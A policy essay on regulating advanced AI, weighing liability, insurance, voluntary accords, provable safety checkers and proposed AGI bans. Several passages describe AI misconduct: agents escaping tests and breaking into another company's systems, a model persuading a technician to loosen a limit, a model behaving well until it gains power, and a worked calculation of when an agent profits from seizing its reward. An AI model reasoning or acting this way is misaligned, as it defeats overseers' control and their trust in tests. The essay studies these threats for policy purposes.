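Compensation for accidents comes mainly through tort law, which lets injured people sue. In a negligence case, they must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. American judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case. A defendant who skipped a precaution was careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose £2 million of extra testing would have prevented a 1 in 100 chance of £500 million in damage. The expected damage is £5 million, so skipping the tests was careless.

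If nobody had thought of the harm, the developer had no estimate of P to put in the formula. Courts then ask what a reasonable person in the developer's position would have foreseen. In a case decided in 1961, oil from a ship called the Wagon Mound had caught fire in Sydney Harbour and burned a wharf. The ship's charterers didn't have to pay for the fire, because they couldn't reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. Two years later, the House of Lords took a broader view of what counts as foreseeable. Workmen had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the defendant was liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable.

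A claimant doesn't have to show that the developer could have foreseen exactly what its system did, only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. After the incidents of 2026, an AI agent breaking into another company's computers is a foreseeable kind of harm, whatever route the agent takes. Negligence law could therefore cover many AI accidents that surprised everyone involved. It is weakest against new kinds of harm, which Howell says advance rules can't prevent.

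It is also difficult to decide who should have foreseen the harm. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary users can't be expected to, because AI sounds convincingly human but fails in ways that people don't. Developers could discover more by testing, but at present they have little incentive to, because a developer that finds a danger can no longer claim ignorance of it. In one court case, Tesla argued that a driver should have stepped in when its Autopilot software made a fatal mistake. In 2025 the jury put about two thirds of the blame on the driver but still held Tesla partly responsible.

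Rane proposes that courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously harm someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of its model's behaviour, or by having outsiders test the model on a representative sample of its real uses. This seems fair, since the developer is best able to produce the evidence. But Rane also wants regulators to force developers to test and disclose, so that courts have evidence to consider, and that requirement would itself be a safety rail.

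Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it has a reason to look for dangers that nobody knows about and to ask whether the activity is worth doing at all. Some people who want to prohibit AGI favour strict liability too. But it doesn't always cover harm that nobody could have foreseen. In 1993 the House of Lords refused to hold a tannery strictly liable for solvent that had seeped through the ground into a water company's borehole, because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills occurred. British product law also gives producers a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A legislature would probably have to pass a new law to make developers pay for unforeseeable harm.

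### Pricing a harm that has never happened

If courts can make developers pay for harm, developers will want insurance, and insurers could charge more for more dangerous systems. Premiums are simple to calculate for ordinary accidents. An insurer that covers 100,000 similar cars and receives 5,000 claims a year, averaging £3,000 each, needs £150 a year per car before its expenses and profit.

Suppose a developer wants £1 billion of cover against a type of accident that has never happened, and comparable companies have operated for a combined 20 years. If the annual probability of an accident is p, the chance of 20 years without one is (1 − p)²⁰, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 14 per cent. A fair annual premium could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly £140 million.

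An insurer can still estimate p by starting with an assumption and updating it with the accident record. If it assumes every value of p is equally likely, 20 years without an accident bring its estimate down to 1 in 22, for a premium of about £45 million. Another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high values, leads to 1 in 42 and about £24 million. The choice of assumption therefore nearly doubles the premium, even though the accident record is the same. That record also comes from older models, so it may be a poor guide to the next one.

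Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a similar problem in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They say that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as with car accidents, or a precise model, as with poker, and that AI catastrophe has neither. They direct this argument at governments that would use such estimates to justify restrictions, but it applies equally to insurers setting premiums.

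Insurers sometimes cover new risks with very little experience to go on, as they did with a commercial satellite in 1965. They can charge extra for the uncertainty, cap the payout, exclude the worst cases and change the price each year. AI adds the problem that many customers may suffer the same loss at once. An insurer might sell 1,000 policies of £10 million, each with a 1 per cent chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, it pays about £100 million a year and very rarely more than £200 million. If all the customers use one model and it fails for all of them at once, the average is still £100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and £10 billion in about one year in 100.

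Insurance can also prevent accidents. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in the United States in 1866, both insured and inspected its customers' boilers. Boilers exploded often enough for inspectors to learn what to look for. Inspectors could learn in the same way from AI products with frequent, minor failures. Howell's approach therefore looks promising for such products, but much less so for a disaster that may happen only once.

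### Losses larger than the company

The main objection to relying on courts and insurers is that a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. Suppose a company worth £20 billion has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing £500 billion of damage, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce the expected damage by £2.5 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than £20 billion, so its expected loss would fall by only £100 million a year. It would refuse to pay £500 million a year for a precaution that prevents five times as much expected damage.

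Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, examines such disasters in *Algorithmic Black Swans*. A black swan is an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Kolt argues that markets won't deal with AI black swans, because developers are under pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the harm to society themselves. Some of the harm is also spread across many people. If AI-generated text makes a country's politics more polarised, millions of people are slightly worse off and perhaps none of them has a case worth bringing.

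Governments could make developers buy insurance or contribute to a shared fund, as the United States has done with nuclear power. American reactor operators carry private insurance and must also contribute to a common pool after a serious accident, while the law caps their total liability. The pool raises more money than one company could, but the cap leaves the public to bear part of the largest losses. Compulsory insurance is also a safety rail, so anyone who opposes all rails can't consistently support it.

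Another reply is to charge for near misses. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when a small accident reveals a risk of an uninsurable one. If an accident that cost £1 million had a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing £500 billion, the developer would pay roughly another £50 million. The company would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, while it still had the money. But the court would need to know that the chance was 1 in 10,000, which the insurer has already been unable to work out.

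Kolt instead wants governments to prepare for disasters they can't predict. They would use several kinds of regulation that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, choose ones they can expand quickly, and keep testing new ones. Liability could be part of this mix. Governments would also give worst-case outcomes more weight when comparing costs with benefits. This weighting is hard to apply because people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology, and somebody has to decide which ones to count.

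### Resilience

A developer's inability to pay matters less if the disaster is smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put resilience at the centre of policy, meaning preparation to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They agree with Howell that rules based on predicting risks suit AI badly. Liability seems better to them, although it can be hard to prove what caused a harm, and fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products.

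They most oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means using licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models to limit who can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. With fewer models, more applications would also share the same weaknesses, just as malicious programs called worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

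Resilience measures target the later steps toward an attack. A would-be bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, which helps whether the customer learned from an AI model or a textbook. Governments can defend against cyberattacks by paying people to find and report weaknesses in the systems of hospitals, schools and power grids.

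Narayanan and Kapoor restate their view in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that dangers unknown even to AI's developers justify extraordinary rules. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. The more of these features it has, they argue, the more justification it needs. They point out that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the best publicly available AI models are at most a few months behind the frontier. If restrictions gain only a few months, they say, the priority should be to strengthen defences. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful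 time.

Their case is good when a criminal misuses somebody else's tool, but weaker when the developer's own system does the damage. Two months after the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. A rule about containing such tests would have restricted the company responsible. The 2025 essay also argued that a system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone let it make consequential decisions. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, for instance, would soon be shut down. But the agents in the 2026 incidents did damage while developers were still testing them.

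*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects to the word "normal" because a technology can arrive gradually without being like earlier ones, although its author thinks the policy conclusions may still be correct. Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, notes that the normal-technology argument doesn't extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes.

In practice, resilience differs fairly little from safety rails. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, compulsory reporting of harmful events and whistleblower protection, much of which the Commons committee also wants. They mainly object to giving governments power over which models exist and who may have them. Their programme also needs a capable state, since governments would have to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies. The 2026 essay admits that the American federal government is not known for doing this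 well.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Another way to avoid new rails is for companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

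The accord asks for four layers of control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials agreed on dates for these layers at a meeting with the companies on 3 December.

| Layer | What it should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
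| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the process and receive the auditors' reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first deadline was four weeks away at the time of that meeting, so the accord had no record of success or failure. It has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it establishes no common auditor and no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore apply quite different tests and both report success. But IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the accord as saying that it may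 make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. Those commitments didn't prevent the agent attacks of 2026, though nobody knows how many other accidents they prevented. In the earlier example of two developers sharing a market, each earned 20 more by skipping the tests, and a promise doesn't change that unless somebody notices the breach and makes it costly. External auditors might notice, but under the accord they report to a committee of the company's own board.

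Existing law may supply some of the missing pressure. Courts in negligence cases often consider an industry's view of good practice, so claimants would have useful evidence against a company that signed the accord and ignored it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts also reports that a White House task force is considering whether existing liability laws could hold AI companies accountable.

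Antitrust law can also discourage restraint. The signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued developers over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Competitors that agree to slow down can look like a cartel, but they would be less likely to have this problem if a statute ordered them all to slow down.

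### What companies did when no law made them stop

Anthropic once went further than the accord by promising to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One reason for the change is that a cautious company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the new condition removes the promise when competition is close, which is when a company is most tempted to take risks.

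Later that year, companies did stop some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

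These decisions suggest that companies sometimes choose caution despite competition. No law required the delays, which are expensive for companies that spend so heavily on computing. The decisions are weaker evidence that self-policing can replace safety rails. The main training pauses came after agents had already escaped their limits, and by September the companies also faced investigations and calls for legislation, so some of their restraint may have come from fear of the law. The companies also decided for themselves what to pause and for how long. OpenAI said that it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it did not need approval from anyone outside the company.

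## The case for requiring proof or fixed limits around the model

Some researchers want governments to require mathematical proof that an AI system stays within stated limits, because anyone with the right software can check a proof without trusting its author. A company's confidence in its own safeguards is harder for outsiders to check. These researchers argue that a regulator wouldn't have to predict what a model will do if something predictable around the model limited what it could do.

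In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and fourteen others named a family of such approaches "guaranteed safe AI". Each has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is accurate.

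### A random controller and a simple checker

Suppose a computer controls the water in a 100-litre tank, and the level must never rise above 90 litres. Every minute the controller picks a number between 0 and 20 at random and asks a valve to add that many litres. Let x be the current level, u the amount requested and d the amount that drains away, which can't be negative. The world model is a single equation:

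next level = x + u − d

The specification is that the level never exceeds 90. A checker between the controller and the valve reads the level x and passes on the request u only if x + u ≤ 90. Otherwise the valve stays shut for that minute.

To prove this, suppose the level is at most 90 when a minute begins. If the checker accepts the request, the next level is at most x + u, which is at most 90. If it refuses, nothing enters the tank and the level can't rise. A tank that starts at or below 90 therefore never exceeds it. The proof covers every possible sequence of requests, including those no tester would think to try, so it holds whether the controller is a pair of dice, a language model or an AGI trying to flood the room.

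But the proof is about the equation, and the equation describes a real tank only under certain assumptions.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The gauge is accurate | If it reads 5 litres low, the level can reach 95 |
| A shut valve lets nothing through | With a leak of 0.1 litres a minute and no drainage, a tank at 90 litres overflows after 100 minutes |
| Water can enter only through the valve | Somebody puts a hose in the tank |
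| Nobody can alter the checker | The controller persuades a technician to raise the limit to 110 |
| The limit is the right one | The shelf under the tank collapses at 85 litres |

The checker also works only if doing nothing is safe. If the tank held fish that needed at least 20 litres of water, refusing requests could kill them, so the engineers would also have to prove that a backup supply worked.

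Guarantees can include probabilities. Suppose the valve opens 1,000 times a day and has at most a one-in-10-million chance of sticking open each time. Over a year's 365,000 openings, the chance that it ever sticks is at most about 3.7 per cent. A regulator could decide whether that was low enough. The one-in-10-million limit would have to come from tests of real valves, so even a proof can depend on statistical evidence.

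### Regulating AGI through provable contracts

In *Regulating AGI*, Steve Omohundro, founder of the company Beneficial AI Research, proposes putting checkers of this kind between an AGI and everything it can act on. He thinks liability law will fail once AGI exists, because an AGI could break into computers, erase the audit records and hide where it came from, leaving the victim with nobody to sue. He also opposes relying on people to approve an AI's actions, as Sanyal and colleagues recommend, because people think too slowly and an AGI could bribe or blackmail them. He wants people to write the limits in advance and machines to enforce them.

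The machines would enforce what he calls provable contracts. These extend smart contracts, which are programs that carry out blockchain transactions once certain conditions are met. Under a provable contract, the AI proposes an action and attaches a proof that the action obeys the contract's rules. A program on secure hardware checks the proof and allows the action only if the proof is valid.

The case for requiring proof depends on the fact that checking a proof is routine, even when finding one is extremely hard. Omohundro points to a 708-line program that checks proofs written in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. A regulator would need to trust only a small checker and the hardware it ran on, however capable the AI that wrote the proof.

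Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, imagine a terrorist group that wants an AGI to help it make and spread a virus. Data-centre chips would not run an AI program without a safety proof, DNA synthesis machines would not make the virus, and drones would not take off. Governments would require the makers of all sufficiently powerful hardware to build in such checks. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this with drug approval, but drug regulators accept statistical evidence from trials, which is much weaker than proof.

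Tegmark and Omohundro's plan requires proof about each action, which even an AI that nobody understands could supply, and also proof about the AI program itself. They concede that language models look "far too messy" for easy verification, so they expect that the powerful systems in use will generally not be neural networks. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI tools would rewrite these as ordinary code with its own proof. People have written and verified some substantial programs this way, including seL4, the core of an operating system, but Tegmark and Omohundro say it took "gargantuan effort".

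They are counting on AI to do most of this work, and progress in automated proof gives them some support. They report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in a Metamath collection in 2020 and a Meta system proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. Omohundro's later essay cites a score of 92.2 per cent on miniF2F, a different test. He also says that AI systems that write verified code are not yet good enough to affect the software industry. A shortage of proofs may be temporary, but better provers would not help a government decide what developers should have to prove.

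### A fixed layer around a variable model

Engineers can build a simpler version of this arrangement now, without requiring proofs from the model. *Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes code and a separate, deterministic program controls what happens next. A guard function checks each attempt, and the work moves to the next step only if the code passes. If it fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model's text still varies from run to run, but all of it must pass the guard before the work can continue.

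Thompson tested the design on three coding tasks with 13 small models. Among models that could follow instructions well enough to qualify, the design raised success rates by up to 66 percentage points and used 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computing as a single attempt. The tests measured whether the code worked, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

The design's safety also depends on how accurate its guards are. Suppose a model writes good code on 10 per cent of attempts, and the guard accepts all the good code and rejects 99 per cent of the bad. In 1,000 attempts, the guard will accept 100 good programs and 9 bad ones. If the system keeps trying until a program passes, about one accepted program in twelve will be bad.

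A limit on each action may not limit the total either. An agent that can't refund more than 100 dollars at a time could still issue 10,000 refunds and lose a million dollars. The checker has to keep a running total, just as the tank's checker reads the level as well as the request.

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that the more freedom an AI system has to act, the more formal structure it needs. They call this the autonomy paradox. They don't count instructions in a prompt as structure, because nothing forces the model to obey them. They want operators to extend an agent's autonomy only after linking each safety requirement to a measurable signal, a planned response and a named person who takes over when something goes wrong. A regulator could inspect all of these without predicting the agent's next action.

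Dai and colleagues would also change how some models generate their output. In the "flow-based" models they favour, randomness enters only when the model draws its starting point, and a deterministic equation then turns that point into the output. Engineers can therefore replay a run and build constraints into the equation. Dai and colleagues offer this as a way to design systems and don't claim that such models perform better. Their paper is conceptual, so it gives reasons to try the approach but little evidence of how well it works.

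### What Rice's theorem rules out

A common objection to all of this is that mathematicians have already shown it to be impossible, usually with reference to Rice's theorem, from 1953. The theorem applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no single procedure can always finish and correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

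No test can determine, for every program, whether it will ever open a valve. A regulator with such a test could use it to find out whether any program, A, ever stops running. The regulator would write a second program, B, that runs A with A's outputs disconnected and opens the valve if A stops, and only then. Testing B would show whether A stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

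This doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program. A program that only prints the number 7 never opens a valve, and the tank's checker never lets the modelled level pass 90. Rice's theorem also allows a regulator to refuse every program that arrives without a valid proof. The price is that the regulator will refuse some safe programs. If 60 programs out of 100 are safe but developers can find proofs for only 20, the regulator approves those 20, turns away 40 other safe ones and approves nothing dangerous. (Strictly, the theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory. But a real machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, so in practice nobody could check them all one by one.)

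Buono (2026) claims in a preprint, *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model*, that the limits also apply to methods that issue certificates for programs and then check them. A method that handled every program, always finished, never certified a bad program and never missed a good one would be the universal test that Rice's theorem forbids. This reasoning is sound for the properties the theorem covers.

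The larger claims are much less convincing. Buono, an independent researcher, applies the argument to the famous open question of whether any program can quickly solve a certain class of hard problems. He concludes that no method of this kind can certify that a given program does so. But if no such program exists, as most computer scientists suspect, his conclusion is false, because a method that rejects every program makes no mistakes and meets all his conditions.

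Buono also says that the obstacle remains when only one program is being checked, but this misreads Rice's theorem. For a single program the correct answer is either yes or no, so one of two trivial procedures, "always say yes" and "always say no", must be right. Finding out which one may be hard, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Buono accepts that a proof about the speed of a particular sorting algorithm is possible. He also says his results don't imply that today's cryptographic systems are insecure, only that nobody can formally certify them.

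The preprint therefore gives AI policymakers no new reason to reject a proof about a particular checker. Rice's theorem means that a government couldn't promise a correct verdict on every program developers submit. It doesn't show that controlling AGI is impossible, which is a broader claim that needs other arguments.

### Harms that are hard to specify

Writing the specification is a more serious problem. A chatbot could talk a lonely person into giving away their savings using only true sentences. Proving that it never would requires a mathematical definition of manipulation that separates such persuasion from honest financial advice. A rule against mentioning money would make a bank's chatbot useless and still allow it to manipulate someone into changing their vote.

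Dai and colleagues distinguish between structural and semantic constraints. Structural constraints, such as a warehouse's capacity or the balance between what enters and leaves a network, determine whether an action is feasible. Semantic constraints concern the content of an output, such as whether it is fair. The tank's limit is structural, while a ban on manipulation is semantic. Proof is much more promising for structural constraints because engineers already describe them with numbers and equations.

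Tegmark and Omohundro know that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise, so they suggest starting with easier goals, such as ensuring that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Achieving this would be very valuable because it would remove many of the software flaws that attackers use. But an agent that stole or guessed a password would have valid credentials, so even this specification leaves out part of what people mean by security.

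For harder cases, Omohundro proposes having AI translate existing textbooks and manuals into formal rules, which he admits would require "enormous effort". Formal versions tend to be 4 to 10 times as long as the originals, so a 500-page safety manual would become 2,000 to 5,000 pages of logic. Somebody would still have to check that those pages meant the same as the manual, because a proof starts from the formal version and can't confirm that it matches the original. If a language model did the translating, its mistakes would become part of the rules.

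Specifications can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. Dai and colleagues mention a recall by the self-driving car company Waymo, which an American regulator disclosed in December 2025. A software problem could make the cars pass stopped school buses. A car may do this while obeying every limit on speed and distance from other objects, so a correct proof about those limits would have missed the problem.

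### When the proof leaves something out

A world model can also be wrong. *On Controllability of AI (2020)* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that "provably safe" AGI is feasible, partly because a proof that relies on current physics may become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Ordinary hardware can also violate a proof's assumptions. Omohundro describes a flaw in common memory chips, in which reading or writing in certain patterns can change data stored nearby. A proof that assumed memory keeps whatever a program stores there would not protect a computer with this flaw.

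Omohundro replies that AGI could write code that provably avoids the dangerous patterns. This works for flaws that somebody has already found. For other flaws, designers can test decisions against the most damaging conditions in a stated set, as Dai and colleagues recommend. In the tank example, a regulator could demand a proof that holds for any leak of up to 0.1 litres a minute. The engineers would then discover that shutting the valve isn't enough and that the tank needs a drain. Requiring proofs is useful because designers have to write down what they are relying on. But a leak of 0.2 litres a minute would still be outside the guarantee, and a capable AGI might search for such gaps.

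People and networks are harder to include in a proof. The technician in the tank example can change the limit, and no equation predicts whether an AGI could persuade them to do so. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest "meta-contracts", which would allow changes to a contract only after a fixed procedure, such as a vote. This would stop one careless person from removing the limit, but an AGI that could persuade one person might persuade several.

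The checks must also cover every route by which the AI could cause the harm. Omohundro notes that people have downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times and can modify them on home computers. He expects that much of the control would have to be applied where AI affects the outside world, with cloud companies, social media sites and drone makers refusing anything that lacks the right records or proofs. He also admits that devices in an attacker's possession are much harder to secure, and that preventing harm this way would require a radical change in infrastructure. Until that happened, a proof about one route would give little assurance about the others. The agents that escaped from tests in 2026 did so from environments their developers had believed were closed.

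Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable AGI, which seems too strong. They argue that if no proof of safety exists, the system has a weakness that a hostile AGI will very probably find. But a proof with a false assumption also leaves a weakness, so their method reduces the number of things that can go wrong but doesn't eliminate them. A proof would still help a lot, because people defending the system could concentrate on the proof's assumptions instead of worrying about every line of code.

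### What a law requiring proof would permit today

The effect of such a law would depend on what developers had to prove. Requiring proof that a model itself could never cause serious harm would in effect ban frontier models, because nobody has formally defined serious harm or can derive a frontier model's behaviour from its parameters. Small verified programs such as seL4 would remain legal. The law could also defeat its own purpose, because Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal relies on powerful AI to write the proofs and the verified code. The law would have to exempt that research, and the exempt systems would be among the most capable.

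If the law required a proof for every action, developers could currently comply only in a few closed settings where the rules are already formal. For instance, a model could propose answers to mathematical problems, and a checker could reject any answer without a valid proof. In other settings, the requirement could not take effect until the secure hardware and formal rules that Omohundro describes are ready.

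A narrower law could require proof only for the fixed layer around the model, and only for harms that the law defined exactly. Many useful products could comply. A payment agent could have a provable daily spending limit, a drug pump a maximum dose and a drone a boundary that it can't cross. The model inside could be as random or opaque as its developer liked. Inspectors would have to check the proof and its assumptions, including that the sensors are accurate, the layer is secure and the model can't bypass it.

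General-purpose chatbots and agents with unrestricted internet access would not fit this scheme well. Their developers could prove a few things, such as that a system stays within a spending limit, but not that it would never manipulate a user or help a criminal. Lawmakers would have to either ban these products or accept weaker evidence about those harms, such as failure rates in tests.

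## The case that no rail will hold and AGI should not be built

Some people doubt that any safeguard can control a system more capable than the people guarding it, so they want governments to prevent anyone from building one. They would be glad if a law requiring proof of safety stopped frontier development.

A ban on building AGI would itself be a safety rail. It would mostly limit inputs that officials can measure before a system exists, especially computing power, so nobody would have to predict the system's behaviour. Supporters of a ban still have to show that AGI is too dangerous to build under weaker rules, that these inputs reliably indicate how dangerous a system would be, and that governments can enforce the limits.

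### What Arvan and Yampolskiy have proved

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that researchers trying to make language models safe are attempting the impossible. He compares two rules a model might have learned: to tell people the truth, or to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Both rules fit everything anyone could observe before that date. Arvan says his peer-reviewed paper in the journal *AI & Society* proves that any set of test results fits infinitely many safe rules and infinitely many dangerous ones.

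That much is right, and philosophers have known a version of it for centuries. The sequence 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16 (keep doubling) or with 14 (n² − n + 2). But the same reasoning implies that aspirin could in principle become poisonous next January, and nobody concludes that drug trials are useless. Arvan also infers that a misaligned model would probably hide its goals just long enough to cause harm. This doesn't follow from the mathematics, because it depends on how likely a model is to learn the dangerous rule.

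He does have a reason to think AI is worse than aspirin, which is that an AI system, unlike a pill, might behave well in order to pass its tests. Suppose a system misbehaves at random in 1 per cent of runs. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests is about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record is good evidence against such a fault. But a system that misbehaves only once it has real power would pass all 1,000. If a regulator thought before the tests that there was a 5 per cent chance the system was of this second kind and a 95 per cent chance it was safe, a clean record should not change those odds. How much this matters in practice depends on whether models can recognise a test, which is a question for experiments.

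Arvan also dismisses efforts to look inside a model, arguing that researchers can examine only a tiny share of the situations it might face. *On Controllability of AI*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, is similarly pessimistic. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) cites Yampolskiy for the view that nobody may ever understand these systems deeply, and replies that fairly simple tools have already found interpretable structure in large language models. But it concedes that the level of understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

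Yampolskiy has offered several arguments that look like proofs. In one, he supposes that a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any human. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. This is a good reason to think nobody could predict every decision, but safety may not require that. A chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can predict that it will win and that it won't move a bishop like a knight. Yampolskiy also imagines ordering an AI to disobey. It can't comply, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. So no system can obey every conceivable order, but one that obeyed all the others would be controllable enough for most purposes.

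Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants to prohibit superintelligence, but in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) he calls these results "formal(ish)" and says they are less thorough and less well vetted than results in pure mathematics. He also hopes that some very different design could have provable safety properties.

Arvan doesn't call for a ban. He thinks society can only make AI behave as it makes people behave, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. But if a dangerous system waits until it can overpower humans, the police will be too late to stop it, so his premises seem to support a ban better than deterrence.

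### Agents that nobody can test safely

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, 2024), published in *Science*, makes a more specific argument about long-term planning agents, which choose actions for their effects over a long period. Developers train some of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward for good results and learns to get more of it. An agent that tries to maximize its reward may do best by taking control of the reward.

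Suppose an agent gets one point on each day that its operator approves of its work, which is nine days out of ten. Over 1,000 days it can expect 900 points. It could instead spend 20 days breaking into the system that awards the points and then give itself one every day, for a total of 980. If the break-in has a 95 per cent chance of success, and failure means that the operator shuts the agent down with no points, the expected total is 931, so the break-in is the better plan. At a 90 per cent chance of success, the expected total falls to 882 and the agent would do better to cooperate. It would also do better to cooperate if the chance were 95 per cent but it planned only 100 days ahead, since it could then expect 90 points from honest work and 76 from the break-in.

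In a sealed test, the agent has almost no chance of a successful break-in, so it cooperates and the result looks reassuring. Giving it a real opportunity would make the test itself dangerous. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Cohen was a research fellow, describes this dilemma. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. An abstract of their article also mentions compulsory reporting.

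The incidents of 2026 partly fit the dilemma, because some agents had a way out of their tests and did real damage. But the agents misbehaved where developers could eventually discover it, so testing did reveal a danger, which counts against the dilemma. Cohen and colleagues could reply that a more capable agent would better judge when it could succeed, and would wait until then.

The reward example also assumes that the agent cares only about points. Researchers disagree about whether training by reward produces a system that pursues reward for its own sake over long periods. If it doesn't, the incentive to seize control could be much weaker. But if a test can't distinguish a safe agent from a dangerous one that is waiting to act, and a mistake could be irreversible, even a modest chance that the agent is dangerous might justify a ban.

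Other researchers see the same danger but don't support a ban. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) warns that an agent could behave harmlessly until a set date, or act only when its supervisors weren't looking. It proposes regulating agents according to how far they operate by themselves.

### Aguirre's plan for closing the gates

Aguirre offers the most detailed plan. He defines AGI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly capable but also narrow. Aguirre thinks the worst dangers arise when one system is strong in all three properties, because it could replace people and escape their control. He wants strict conditions on anything close to AGI and a hard limit that prevents superintelligence.

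The plan begins with developers reporting how much computation their AI systems use, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point). They would report the total used to train any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the speed of any system that runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. They could start with honest quarterly estimates. Later, each output would carry a cryptographic record of the computation behind it.

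Aguirre's rules for counting training computation would close a loophole. A developer can train a small model on text written by a large one, a technique called distillation, and so get much of the large model's ability with far less computation. Under the rules, the small model's total includes the large model's training. If the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the small one took 10²⁴, the small one would count as slightly more than 10²⁶.

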